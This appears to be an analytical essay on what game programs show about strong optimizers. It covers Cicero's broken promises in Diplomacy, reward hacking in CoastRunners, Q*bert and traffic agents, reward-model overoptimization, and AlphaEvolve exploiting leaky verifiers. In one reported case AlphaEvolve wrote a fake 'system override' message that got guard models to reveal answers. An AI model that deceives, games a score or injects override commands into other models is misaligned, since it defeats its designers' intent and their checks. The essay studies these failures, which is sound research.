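A guarantee of approaching an equilibrium may matter in practice for two-player games. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players, but people learned to beat them with more practice. They suggest this may be because the training methods had no such guarantee. DeepNash, the 2022 Stratego program, did aim for an equilibrium, and according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, it used no search. Ataraxos has since overtaken it. Straka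 and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent by ordinary self-play, with a reward only for winning or losing. Training an adversary against it, as Wang and colleagues did in Go, would test it harder than two months on a public ladder.

### Programs that don't take advantage of people

Pluribus played a fixed strategy and never adapted to its opponents' habits, and Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents. Both won mostly because people made mistakes that cost them money against a sound strategy.

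Bowling and colleagues put the poker program Cepheus online for the public to play. They sorted 821 regular visitors into five groups by their results in half of their games, then used the other half to measure how much each group lost. Cepheus played the same strategy against everyone, but the weakest group lost 225 mbb and the strongest lost 87 mbb.

A program can therefore be almost impossible to exploit and still win less than it could. Suppose Bob folds to every bet. Alice's balanced strategy earns $75 a hand, while betting every time would earn $100. By Yudkowsky's definition, a program that kept playing the balanced strategy would be inefficient relative to anyone who had watched Bob and could recommend betting every time.

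Bob might be setting a trap, and could start calling if Alice starts betting everything. Brown and Sandholm give this as a reason to avoid exploiting opponents, and add that existing methods for learning an opponent's habits need too many hands. Whether sticking to equilibrium is a mistake therefore depends on how sure the observer is that Bob won't change. Against a visitor who has folded too often for 5,000 hands, it is probably a small but foreseeable mistake.

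### How Cicero plays Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for provinces called supply centres. Each turn, they talk in private, then submit their orders at the same time. Nobody can win early without allies, but *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy* notes that no agreement is binding, and only one player can capture enough of the board to win outright.

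Self-play alone is risky in such a game. A program might learn to cooperate beautifully with its own copies in ways that human players don't recognise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), presented Cicero, the program from Meta, which anchors its planning to the way people play. For each possible set of orders $a$, its planner combines the probability $\tau(a)$ that a person would choose it with its estimated value $Q(a)$:

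$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people would defend 80% of the time and attack 20%, and the planner assigns a value of 0.5 to defending and 0.7 to attacking. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the planner attacks about 65% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 1, it attacks 23% of the time, which is close to the human rate.

The planner also predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversation so far. According to Meta (2022), the resulting plan controls a language model, which writes messages telling other players about Cicero's plans and proposing moves to them.

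Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. *Meta AI announces Cicero* reports that the program scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This result is strong but not superhuman, since many people could still be better.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen games of Diplomacy between Cicero and people. Cicero won nearly all of them, including games against top players. This makes it more plausible that Cicero is superhuman, though two dozen games is a small number for a game with seven players.

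Another experiment tested how much talking helps Cicero. In 180 games that Cicero played only against itself, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. Depending on the game, those three sent Cicero's normal messages, only its messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random ones, a difference that could have been chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. The result suggests that most of Cicero's strength comes from tactics, though copies of Cicero may need less persuading than people do.

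### Did Cicero lie?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and emphasised their efforts to make it so. Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), using messages from Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and promised to support England while secretly arranging with Germany to attack it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this as an example of premeditated deception. In another case, Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia. It also let a human player believe that it was a person with a girlfriend.

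The two sides partly disagree about what honesty requires. Cicero's language model writes messages based on the moves Cicero currently plans, which should make most promises sincere at the time. But the planner replans as the game goes on and can break a promise if a different move now looks better. *AI Deception* argues that an honest commitment must also be kept. By that standard, Cicero's design allows dishonesty even if every message matches its plan when sent. If Park and colleagues read the promise to England correctly, it was also insincere when Cicero made it.

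They picked their examples, so the examples can't show how often Cicero deceives people. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this by training a program to extract the moves that players propose or promise in their messages, then comparing those with what the players did. They counted a broken commitment when a promised move was missing from the player's final orders. They counted persuasion when a player made a move that another player had suggested and that wasn't in the orders the player wrote before any talking. Human players also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they thought were lies.

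Suppose Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden. If it attacks England in Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. It has also broken the commitment if it moves to Denmark to defend against France and forgets to tell England, though few people would call that a lie. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden because England asked, England has persuaded it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found Cicero less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could also reliably tell that it was a program. Their method misses many promises, because people often leave out details that both sides already know. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that Cicero won by being an unusually skilled liar. Cicero probably lied less than its opponents, as Meta claimed, but it did break promises, as Park and colleagues said.

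### Language models at the Diplomacy board

More recent programs use language models for strategy as well as conversation. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play a version of Diplomacy without negotiation and tested it against several opponents, including Cicero without its search. In each game, the model controlled one power and copies of one opponent controlled the other six. The model won 22.3% of the time, whereas seven equal players would each average 14.3%.

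*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including messages, with no special training. Larger models played best, though smaller ones played adequately. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also uses Diplomacy to compare language models, such as GPT-4o and o1, which are far weaker than newer models. Neither paper shows that a language model plays better than the best human players.

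### Deceiving players and deceiving operators

A poker program's bluffs are almost no evidence about whether an advanced AI will deceive the people who run it, as some theorists worry. The rules reward bluffing, so a program should bluff whether or not it would ever deceive its operators, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The program also cannot deceive them, because it can only fold, call or bet, and they can look at its cards and strategy.

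Cicero can write whole sentences, but only to the other players, and its score depends on supply centres, which it wouldn't win by misleading its developers. The developers can also read the planned moves behind each message, and Wongkamjan and colleagues used those plans to measure persuasion. Cicero's story about having a girlfriend comes closest to deception outside the game, since it concerned who was playing rather than what would happen on the board. But it was addressed to a player, and a language model trained on human conversations could produce such a remark without planning to gain from it.

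Cicero is better evidence about how hard it is to make a system honest when its goal rewards broken promises. *AI Deception* concludes that systems can learn to deceive even when their developers try to prevent it. But Cicero's developers mainly constrained its messages and left the planner free to abandon a deal. Researchers could test the conclusion more fairly by subtracting points from the planner's score for every broken promise, then counting how many promises Cicero still breaks. To test whether programs deceive their operators, they would need to add a referee who asks each program for its real plans, and let a program gain supply centres by lying to the referee.

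## What strong optimizers do with a flawed score

Cicero's developers wanted it to keep its promises, but keeping one added nothing to its planner's score. The claim that very strong optimizers exploit proxies is about gaps like this one between the score and what the designers wanted.

The claim is based on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a rule that banks must hold 3% capital reserves. Accountants rearrange the balance sheet to get the highest figure the law allows, and the figure becomes a less reliable sign of the bank's stability. Similarly, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which would have made line counts a worse measure of their useful work.

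In both examples, people game the measure on purpose. But even without that intention, a program that picks whatever scores highest on a proxy will tend to pick options whose scores are too high. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for this.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a program chooses among $n$ options that are all worth the same. Its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the program picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the luckiest error. On average, that error is

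$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that an error falls below $x$. The integral covers every way for one option to come out on top with error $x$ while the other $n-1$ errors are smaller. The result is about 1.03 for 4 options, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

The program overestimates the value of the option it picks, but its choice is no worse than any other because all the options are equal. In a second case, the other options are worth 0 and there is also a safe option worth 1, whose value the program estimates without error.

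| Risky options | Average error of the best-looking one | Chance the program prefers it to the safe option | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The more options the program considers, the worse it does. This happens because its errors are largest for the worst options. If the errors are equally large everywhere and the true values vary, a wider search still pays. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal. Suppose that both also average 0, and call their standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Z$. By their formula, an option with a proxy score of $p$ is really worth, on average,

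$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}\;p$$

If both standard deviations are 1, half of any apparent gain is real. The best-looking of 100 options will appear to be worth about 3.55 but will actually be worth about 1.77. Searching 1,000 options raises the actual value to about 2.29.

People can mean two things by Goodhart's law. The weaker claim is that the proxy increasingly overstates the true result, which follows from almost any random error. The stronger claim is that the true result eventually gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves "overoptimization" for a decline in the true result as the proxy rises.

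*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how such a decline can occur. It divides a proxy $r$ into the true quality of an answer, $q$, and a spurious feature, $s$, such as a confident tone:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6. A good answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$ gets a proxy score of $r = 0.58$, while a mediocre but confident one with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$ gets $r = 0.66$. A program that selects hard enough for $r$ will pick the mediocre answer. The paper gives an example where training makes answers worse even though the proxy had seemed to predict quality well.

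### Searching with a fallible value network

A game program's tree search chooses among moves using a value network that makes errors, so the selection effect applies to it too. If 16 moves are equally good and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, the highest-rated move will at first be rated about 0.18 too high.

But the search then sends more simulations through that move, and each one evaluates a new position. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 evaluations is typically off by only about 0.01, and the move loses its false lead. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the exact result is known from the rules. The program in the table, by contrast, got no new information about the option it favoured.

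Averaging evaluations doesn't help when their errors have a common cause. Once KataGo has built a vulnerable ring, nearly every position the search examines contains it. The network overrates all of these positions, so averaging a hundred evaluations may be hardly more accurate than using one.

Since the 1980s, researchers have known of artificial games in which looking further ahead leads to worse decisions, a problem they call lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked for it in the family of search algorithms that includes AlphaZero's. In their games, every position is either won or lost. At least one move from a winning position keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0, every move keeps the win, and if it is 1, only one does.

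They proved that when $\gamma$ is 1, more search can make decisions worse even if every evaluation is perfect. The proof requires an exploration constant of at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for a search of $N$ nodes. For 100 nodes that is about 330, whereas AlphaZero's constant, in a slightly different formula, is about 1.25. In experiments, they also found the problem under a wide range of conditions in these artificial games.

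According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, earlier work on traditional search found that the problem was not widespread in real games, though it appeared in parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah. It was worst in games where neighbouring positions often have very different values. In the endgame tests of Leela Chess Zero, more search removed most of the network's errors. Strong programs optimize a flawed value estimate very hard and usually play better as a result, so optimizing a proxy harder does not always make results worse.

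### Chess and Go leave little to exploit

The value network is a proxy inside the program, but success is measured by the result of the game, and the designers wanted the program to win. A chess program that finds a strange new way to checkmate has done its job. AlphaZero's good behaviour is therefore very weak evidence of what a strong optimizer would do with a bad score. Even in Go, though, there is a small gap between the score and what people intend. The adversary that got KataGo to pass too early exploited a difference between computer scoring and the way people settle a finished game.

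A strong optimizer can sacrifice what its score leaves out, as AlphaGo did with its margin of victory. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. When AlphaGo was ahead in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it often played slack moves, giving up points that a professional would have taken.

Suppose one move wins 98% of the time, usually by 15 points, and another wins 99% of the time, usually by one point. AlphaGo should choose the second, because it maximizes its chance of winning, whatever the margin. This does no harm in Go. But if its designers had wanted large margins and had used wins as a proxy, AlphaGo would have given up much of what they wanted while its record looked excellent.

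### Games with a real gap

Video games are a better test because their points often reward something other than what the programmer wants the player to do. The best-known examples of this are fairly old.

In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that studied recordings of people playing Nintendo games to find numbers in the console's memory that went up as the players progressed. It then searched for button presses that raised those numbers. The program played Tetris badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game indefinitely.

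In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat race that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

In 2018, researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to train agents on the Atari game Q\*bert. One agent completed the first level and then hopped around in a seemingly random pattern that triggered a bug. The platforms started to blink, the next level never began, and the agent collected a huge number of points.

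OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents exploited the physics of their simulated world. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls of the hiders' shelter, because the simulation let them move a box while standing on it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention a simpler trick from the same project, in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly when leaving the play area carried no penalty.

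None of this took a superhuman optimizer, since Murphy's program couldn't play Tetris competently. These stories show that an optimizer can find parts of a game that its designers never considered. But people collect them because they are funny, so we can't infer from them how often a flawed score leads to trouble. Two studies from 2022 directly tested a separate question, whether stronger optimizers exploit scores more.

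### Do more capable agents exploit proxies more?

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and separately measured their performance on the true goal. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Proxies tested | True result fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
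|---|---|---|---|
| controlling cars in traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| setting epidemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| the Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| giving insulin to a patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was mainly a short average journey, but the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that they never merged.

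Suppose 20 cars travel at 50 km/h if the last one merges. If it stops instead, the other 19 can travel at 60 km/h. Stopping raises the average speed from 50 to 57 km/h, but the passenger in the stopped car never gets home.

Longer training could also lower the true score. With one Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to flying smoothly, the true score rose with the proxy early in training and then fell, though larger networks did no harm. With the other Riverraid proxy, which rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks usually improved the true score as well. However, some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

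Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply bad ones. In most cases the proxy and the true goal were strongly and positively correlated, even among the games that the trained agents played, so a designer could not have relied on a high correlation to show that a proxy was safe to optimize.

The traffic results are the most convincing. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the "true" goal was to spend less money. Many patients would prefer the supposedly exploitative treatment. In the epidemic task, the agent imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the true goal also included political cost. Whether these agents did badly depends on how much weight someone gives to what the proxy omitted. The researchers designed all nine proxies themselves,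 so the rate of five out of nine doesn't show how often real proxies fail.

Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring human preferences accurately takes many ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of the human and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

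They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold reward followed these curves:

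$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the gain peaks at $d = 2$ and falls to zero at $d = 4$. For best-of-$n$, $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers, and choosing the best of about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

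Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. They think random noise in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, while answers unlike those in the proxy's training data cause the gold reward's eventual decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to favour length, even though extra length stops helping past some point.

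*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for answer length didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. Surprisingly, its gold reward peaked at almost the same $d$, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, so by this measure the more capable model didn't exploit the proxy more.

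This finding can be reconciled with that of Pan and colleagues, who varied something different. In their traffic task, a larger network could learn a strategy that a smaller one didn't find. Gao and colleagues applied the same amount of optimization to two models that could already write good answers, and compared the results. These suggest that the amount of optimization matters more than model size, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

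### AlphaEvolve and its verifiers

The best recent evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new one, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. In most experiments, each program is itself a search method that has a fixed time to find the best object it can.

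Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. For example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. On other problems it fell short of what people had already found, so it isn't superhuman on every problem. It is narrow in that each run has one problem and one score, although the language model inside it has broad knowledge.

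The researchers also observed a "cheating phenomenon". One source was what they call a leaky verifier, an evaluator that accepts objects that break the rules. For instance, a rule might require that a function never be negative, but a computer can check only a finite number of points. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ equals zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and is negative everywhere in between, so an evaluator that checks only those points would wrongly accept it.

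The project's first problem went wrong in a similar way. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at separate points and is reliable only if the function is well behaved between them. AlphaEvolve always produced a wildly irregular function that exploited this approximation and got an impossibly high score.

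A narrow spike in such a function can make an evaluator overestimate the area. If the sample points are 0.01 apart, a spike of height 100 that falls on one of them adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the estimate. If the spike is only 0.0001 wide, its real area is 0.01, so the estimate of its area is a hundred times too high.

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified a hidden function. The program could look up the function's value at a point or question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Both counted against the program, and questions counted more. At first the evolved programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the oracle would reveal the formula while answering, and the best programs were those that got it to do this fastest.

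In one logic puzzle, cheap language models played three guards, of whom one always told the truth, one always lied and one did either depending on the question. AlphaEvolve had to write two yes-or-no questions that would locate a $110 prize. Within minutes it found a logically perfect strategy, but the convoluted questions confused the guards, and it won only $83 on average. After many rewordings, it produced a message that announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth from then on, which won the full $110 every time.

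The message violated the intent of the puzzle, but the score measured only money. The message is weaker evidence about optimizers in general than the false integrals are, because the language model that wrote it had already learned that such tricks work on other language models. Finding the false integrals required only optimizing the score.

AlphaEvolve's attempt at a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows the same thing without any cheating. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an $n \times n$ grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. The researchers' prompt asked for a method that works for every $n$, but they scored programs only on values of $n$ that are perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for perfect squares, but the program the researchers examined gave inconsistent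 results for other sizes. The search improved what the evaluator measured, and asking for a general method in the prompt didn't make that program reliable at other sizes.

Georgiev and colleagues don't say how many of the 67 problems involved cheating, so we can't calculate a rate from their paper. But it describes failures as well as successes, which makes it more informative than a collection of anecdotes. *Goodhart's Curse* predicts that optimization will find the places where a proxy scores too high, and AlphaEvolve found such places in at least three quite different evaluators.

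### Can designers just fix the score?

One reply is that people notice and repair such failures, as the AlphaEvolve team did. They limited the oracle to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, although the cheap model still got many answers wrong. For the overlap problem, they say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width, which cannot contain hidden spikes.

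They were more careful with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can be moved around a corner in a corridor. In a three-dimensional version, their code counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. This gave a guaranteed minimum volume of 1.81, and their best estimate is 1.84. Errors in this kind of score can only make it too low, so an optimizer can't gain from them.

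*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, treats it as part of the mathematician's job to design an evaluator whose score reflects the mathematics they care about, and then to prove whatever general statement the results suggest.

Another kind of repair changes how the program uses the score. *All I know is Goodhart* argues that an optimizer can reduce or even remove the effect by using all the information it has about its own uncertainty. In the example with the safe option, a program given the information that the risky estimates differed only because of errors would ignore those differences and take the safe option every time. But this requires a good idea of where the errors are and how large they can get, and a designer who didn't foresee the spikes wouldn't have allowed for them.

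The program could also optimize less. In the comments on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, one participant defends mild optimization, such as helping someone write a post without putting in maximum effort. The reply is that optimizing less reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The same discussion raises the concern that if AI systems improve very quickly, people may not be able to notice and correct a deviation before it does damage.

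Fresh feedback also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, should raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and a total distance $d$ of 4, a single round of reinforcement learning gives a gold reward of about 2.6, while four rounds give 4. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up, which they did not test. It also assumes that the new ratings are correct.

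All these repairs depend on someone finding out that the score is wrong. This was easy in the overlap problem, because mathematicians had already proved that no function could score above 0.411. It was also easy in CoastRunners, because anyone could watch the boat going in circles. In the traffic task, a city that monitored only average speed would have seen an improvement. To notice the problem, it would have needed to measure journey times or hear from the people stuck on the ramp.

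Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect problematic agents without access to the true goal. Their detectors compared each agent's behaviour with that of a trusted agent and flagged large differences. A detector that guesses will correctly rank an acceptable agent against a problematic one 50% of the time. Their detectors did so between 45% and 89% of the time, depending on the task, and each of the three fell below 60% on at least one task. An agent trained to avoid detection would presumably be harder to catch. The sudden drops add to the difficulty, because tests on smaller networks may not reveal them in advance.

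Failures are hardest to repair when they also fool the person checking. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that trained on human ratings and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Raters scored it well, so more ratings from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the behavior. A second camera could have exposed the problem, but some tasks can't be checked from a second view.

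## Does narrowness disqualify the evidence?

A defender of the claims about superhuman optimizers can accept every result so far and still object that the programs were too narrow to count. KataGo can do nothing but evaluate Go boards, so its trouble with rings may only show what happens to an optimizer that can't think about anything else. This objection works against some uses of game programs but not others, depending on what each claim requires of the system.

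### What a chess program lacks

The off-switch is the clearest example of the objection. According to Arbital, an AI would resist shutdown if it had two abilities. One is strategic awareness, which means having a world-model that includes facts such as "I run on computing hardware" and "my goals are less likely to come true if someone switches me off". The other is consequentialism across domains, which means reasoning backward from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, whatever subjects those actions involve.

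An AI seeking more computing power might work out that it could use its memory chips to imitate a mobile phone signal, get onto the internet that way, and reach more computers. It would also have to expect people to stop it if they noticed. Arbital's comparison with bees and beavers is about combining subjects in this way, since neither animal can study the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. A chess program can't combine subjects like this, and neither can a program that learns dozens of Atari games.

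Strategic awareness comes in degrees. Arbital suggests that an AI might roughly understand its situation, including the fact that its programmers can change its goals, before it knows anything about phones or internet security. That rough understanding, which chess programs lack, could give the AI a reason to resist, even if it couldn't yet do so effectively.

The available actions matter too. Arbital treats noughts and crosses as too simple for extra intelligence to help, but makes an exception for the real-world problem of beating a person at it, because a player could bribe or distract the person. In an online discussion of Stockfish's queen-odds games, one participant used this difference to argue that narrow intelligence is a different kind of thing from general intelligence, so a superintelligence wouldn't resemble a collection of Stockfishes for cooking, navigation and so on. Stockfish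 can't edit the file that stores the position, or punch and rob its opponent, but a superintelligence in a hopeless position might find some such way to win.

The same participant conceded that narrow programs set a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. On this view, only a program's successes count as evidence about superintelligence. That is reasonable for claims about what is possible. If one machine can beat every human at Go, then machines can do it, even if many other programs play badly. But the claim that very strong optimizers make no foreseeable errors is a general rule about such systems, so failures could refute it.

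### An AlphaGo that discovers its operators

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a Go program that becomes aware of the outside world. He begins with the real AlphaGo. Its world has 361 points, each empty or occupied by a black or white stone, and it can only place stones. It has no information about its computer, the code that decides who won, or the fact that its opponent in training is a version of itself. However much it improves, it keeps winning about half of its training games, because the opponent improves too.

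Russell imagines a program, AlphaGo++, whose design is closer to human-level intelligence. It wouldn't assume that the board is the whole world, because that leaves too much unexplained, including where the opponent's moves come from and what physical process produces its own decisions. By experimenting, it would work out how its computer operates and infer that other beings exist. It would arrange stones in patterns to see whether anyone could interpret them, develop a language, and eventually persuade people to reprogram its reward so that it always got +1.

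Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains. The rats pressed it until they collapsed, without stopping to eat or drink. The real AlphaGo can't wirehead, because none of its moves affects the code that computes its reward. Russell worries most about systems that get their rewards from people, because a capable enough system could learn to control those people. He proposes having the system treat the reward signal as information about the real reward. It would then gain nothing by faking the signal, and would lose a source of information.

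It isn't clear that a program could learn all this from a Go board. The rules are the same on every computer, so AlphaGo couldn't work out from the stones what hardware it was running on. If nobody looks at the training games, nobody will respond to any pattern of stones it plays. Self-play also doesn't reward a program for reasoning about who built it. More of the same training would make AlphaGo better at Go without making it aware of its operators. Russell doesn't claim otherwise, since he gives AlphaGo++ a different design.

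Unlike AlphaGo, a system trained on human writing has been exposed to text about computers and off-switches, and it can produce any text. If someone trained it hard never to lose at chess, the easiest solution might be to refuse to play. Others in the same online discussion expected only an ordinary chatbot that is also very good at chess. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some general models cheat at chess. AlphaGo and such a system differ partly in what they can observe and do, so strong optimization alone doesn't produce strategic awareness.

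### What each claim requires

The claims differ in how much they demand of a system.

| Claim about very strong optimizers | What the system needs | Can a game program test it? |
|---|---|---|
| they make no errors that people can foresee | strong optimization | yes, within its game |
| their judgments are consistent | strong optimization | yes, within its game |
| they exploit a flawed score | strong optimization | yes, if the score has a flaw |
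| they pursue subgoals the game offers | strong optimization and planning | yes |
| they resist shutdown | strategic awareness and a way to interfere | no |
| they deceive their overseers on purpose | a model of the overseers and a way to mislead them | no |
| they redesign themselves to become more capable | access to their own design | no |

Efficiency requires only strong optimization, because its definition includes the words "within a domain". Arbital lists efficiency and general intelligence as separate advanced properties. Whether coherence also requires only strong optimization is more debatable, because Yudkowsky's argument for it assumes optimization that is general as well as strong.

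Subgoals appear in the table twice, as moves in the game and as resistance to shutdown, and Arbital's definition of consequentialism explains why. A consequentialist looks for an action $X$ that makes an outcome $Y$ probable. According to Arbital, this is enough, other things being equal, to produce instrumental strategies, provided they lie within the range of $X$ that the system can effectively search. For a chess program, $X$ ranges over sequences of moves and $Y$ is a win. That range includes keeping the king safe but not protecting the power supply. The theory therefore applies to the program but predicts only subgoals on the board.

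A system can mislead people without having a model of them. The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball fooled its human raters, but optimization of a flawed score can explain its behaviour without assuming that it understood what a rater was. It is a stronger claim that a system will deliberately mislead people to stop them from interfering with its plans.

Self-play can look like self-improvement, since each network learns from a search that the previous network guided. But people wrote the learning algorithm, and it stays the same throughout training. In Arbital's account of an intelligence explosion, each improvement a system makes to itself triggers a larger one. Suppose the first improvement is worth 1 unit and each one triggers another that is $k$ times as large. If $k$ is below 1, the total is

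$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The total is 2 units if $k$ is 0.5, 10 units if $k$ is 0.9, and grows without limit if $k$ is 1 or more. We can't learn from AlphaZero's training what $k$ would be for a system that rewrites its own learning algorithm. We might still be able to test this with a narrow system one day. Arbital notes that nobody knows whether self-improvement requires general intelligence, so a program that only designed learning algorithms might improve itself without any concept of its operators.

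All of this assumes that game programs try to win, and Russell doubts that assumption. When AlphaGo evaluates every move as losing, it picks moves more or less at random instead of looking for the trickiest one, because it assumes that its opponent will play perfectly. In positions too hard to calculate, it sometimes makes a losing mistake, and Russell remarks that a machine that only wanted to give its opponent an exciting game might do the same. He prefers to describe AlphaGo as the result of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning. He thinks that reasoning from "suppose that robot R has purpose P" is fine for intuition but can't lead to theorems about real machines.

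KataGo's errors are still relevant. Its designers trained it to win, and it usually does, but the ring attack makes it lose. Future general systems will presumably also come from imperfect training, so Russell's caution applies at least as much to predictions about them.

### Would generality remove the blind spots?

A defender could accept the table and still argue that a system needs general abilities to become efficient at Go or anything else. KataGo's trouble with rings gives this argument some support. An amateur can save a threatened ring by counting its liberties one at a time, and people learn to count long before they learn Go. A general AI could count them too, or write a short program to do it. After losing three games in the same way, it could look for the pattern. It could also train an adversary against a copy of itself, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, and fix the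 flaws this exposed before anyone exploited them.

Chess provides a similar case. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish evaluates as better for the side with more material, although the extra material is useless. When the author stepped through a line that Stockfish recommended, the evaluation soon changed to a draw. Leela Chess Zero does no better. These positions come up in real games, so Stockfish's many contributors have almost certainly tried to fix the problem.

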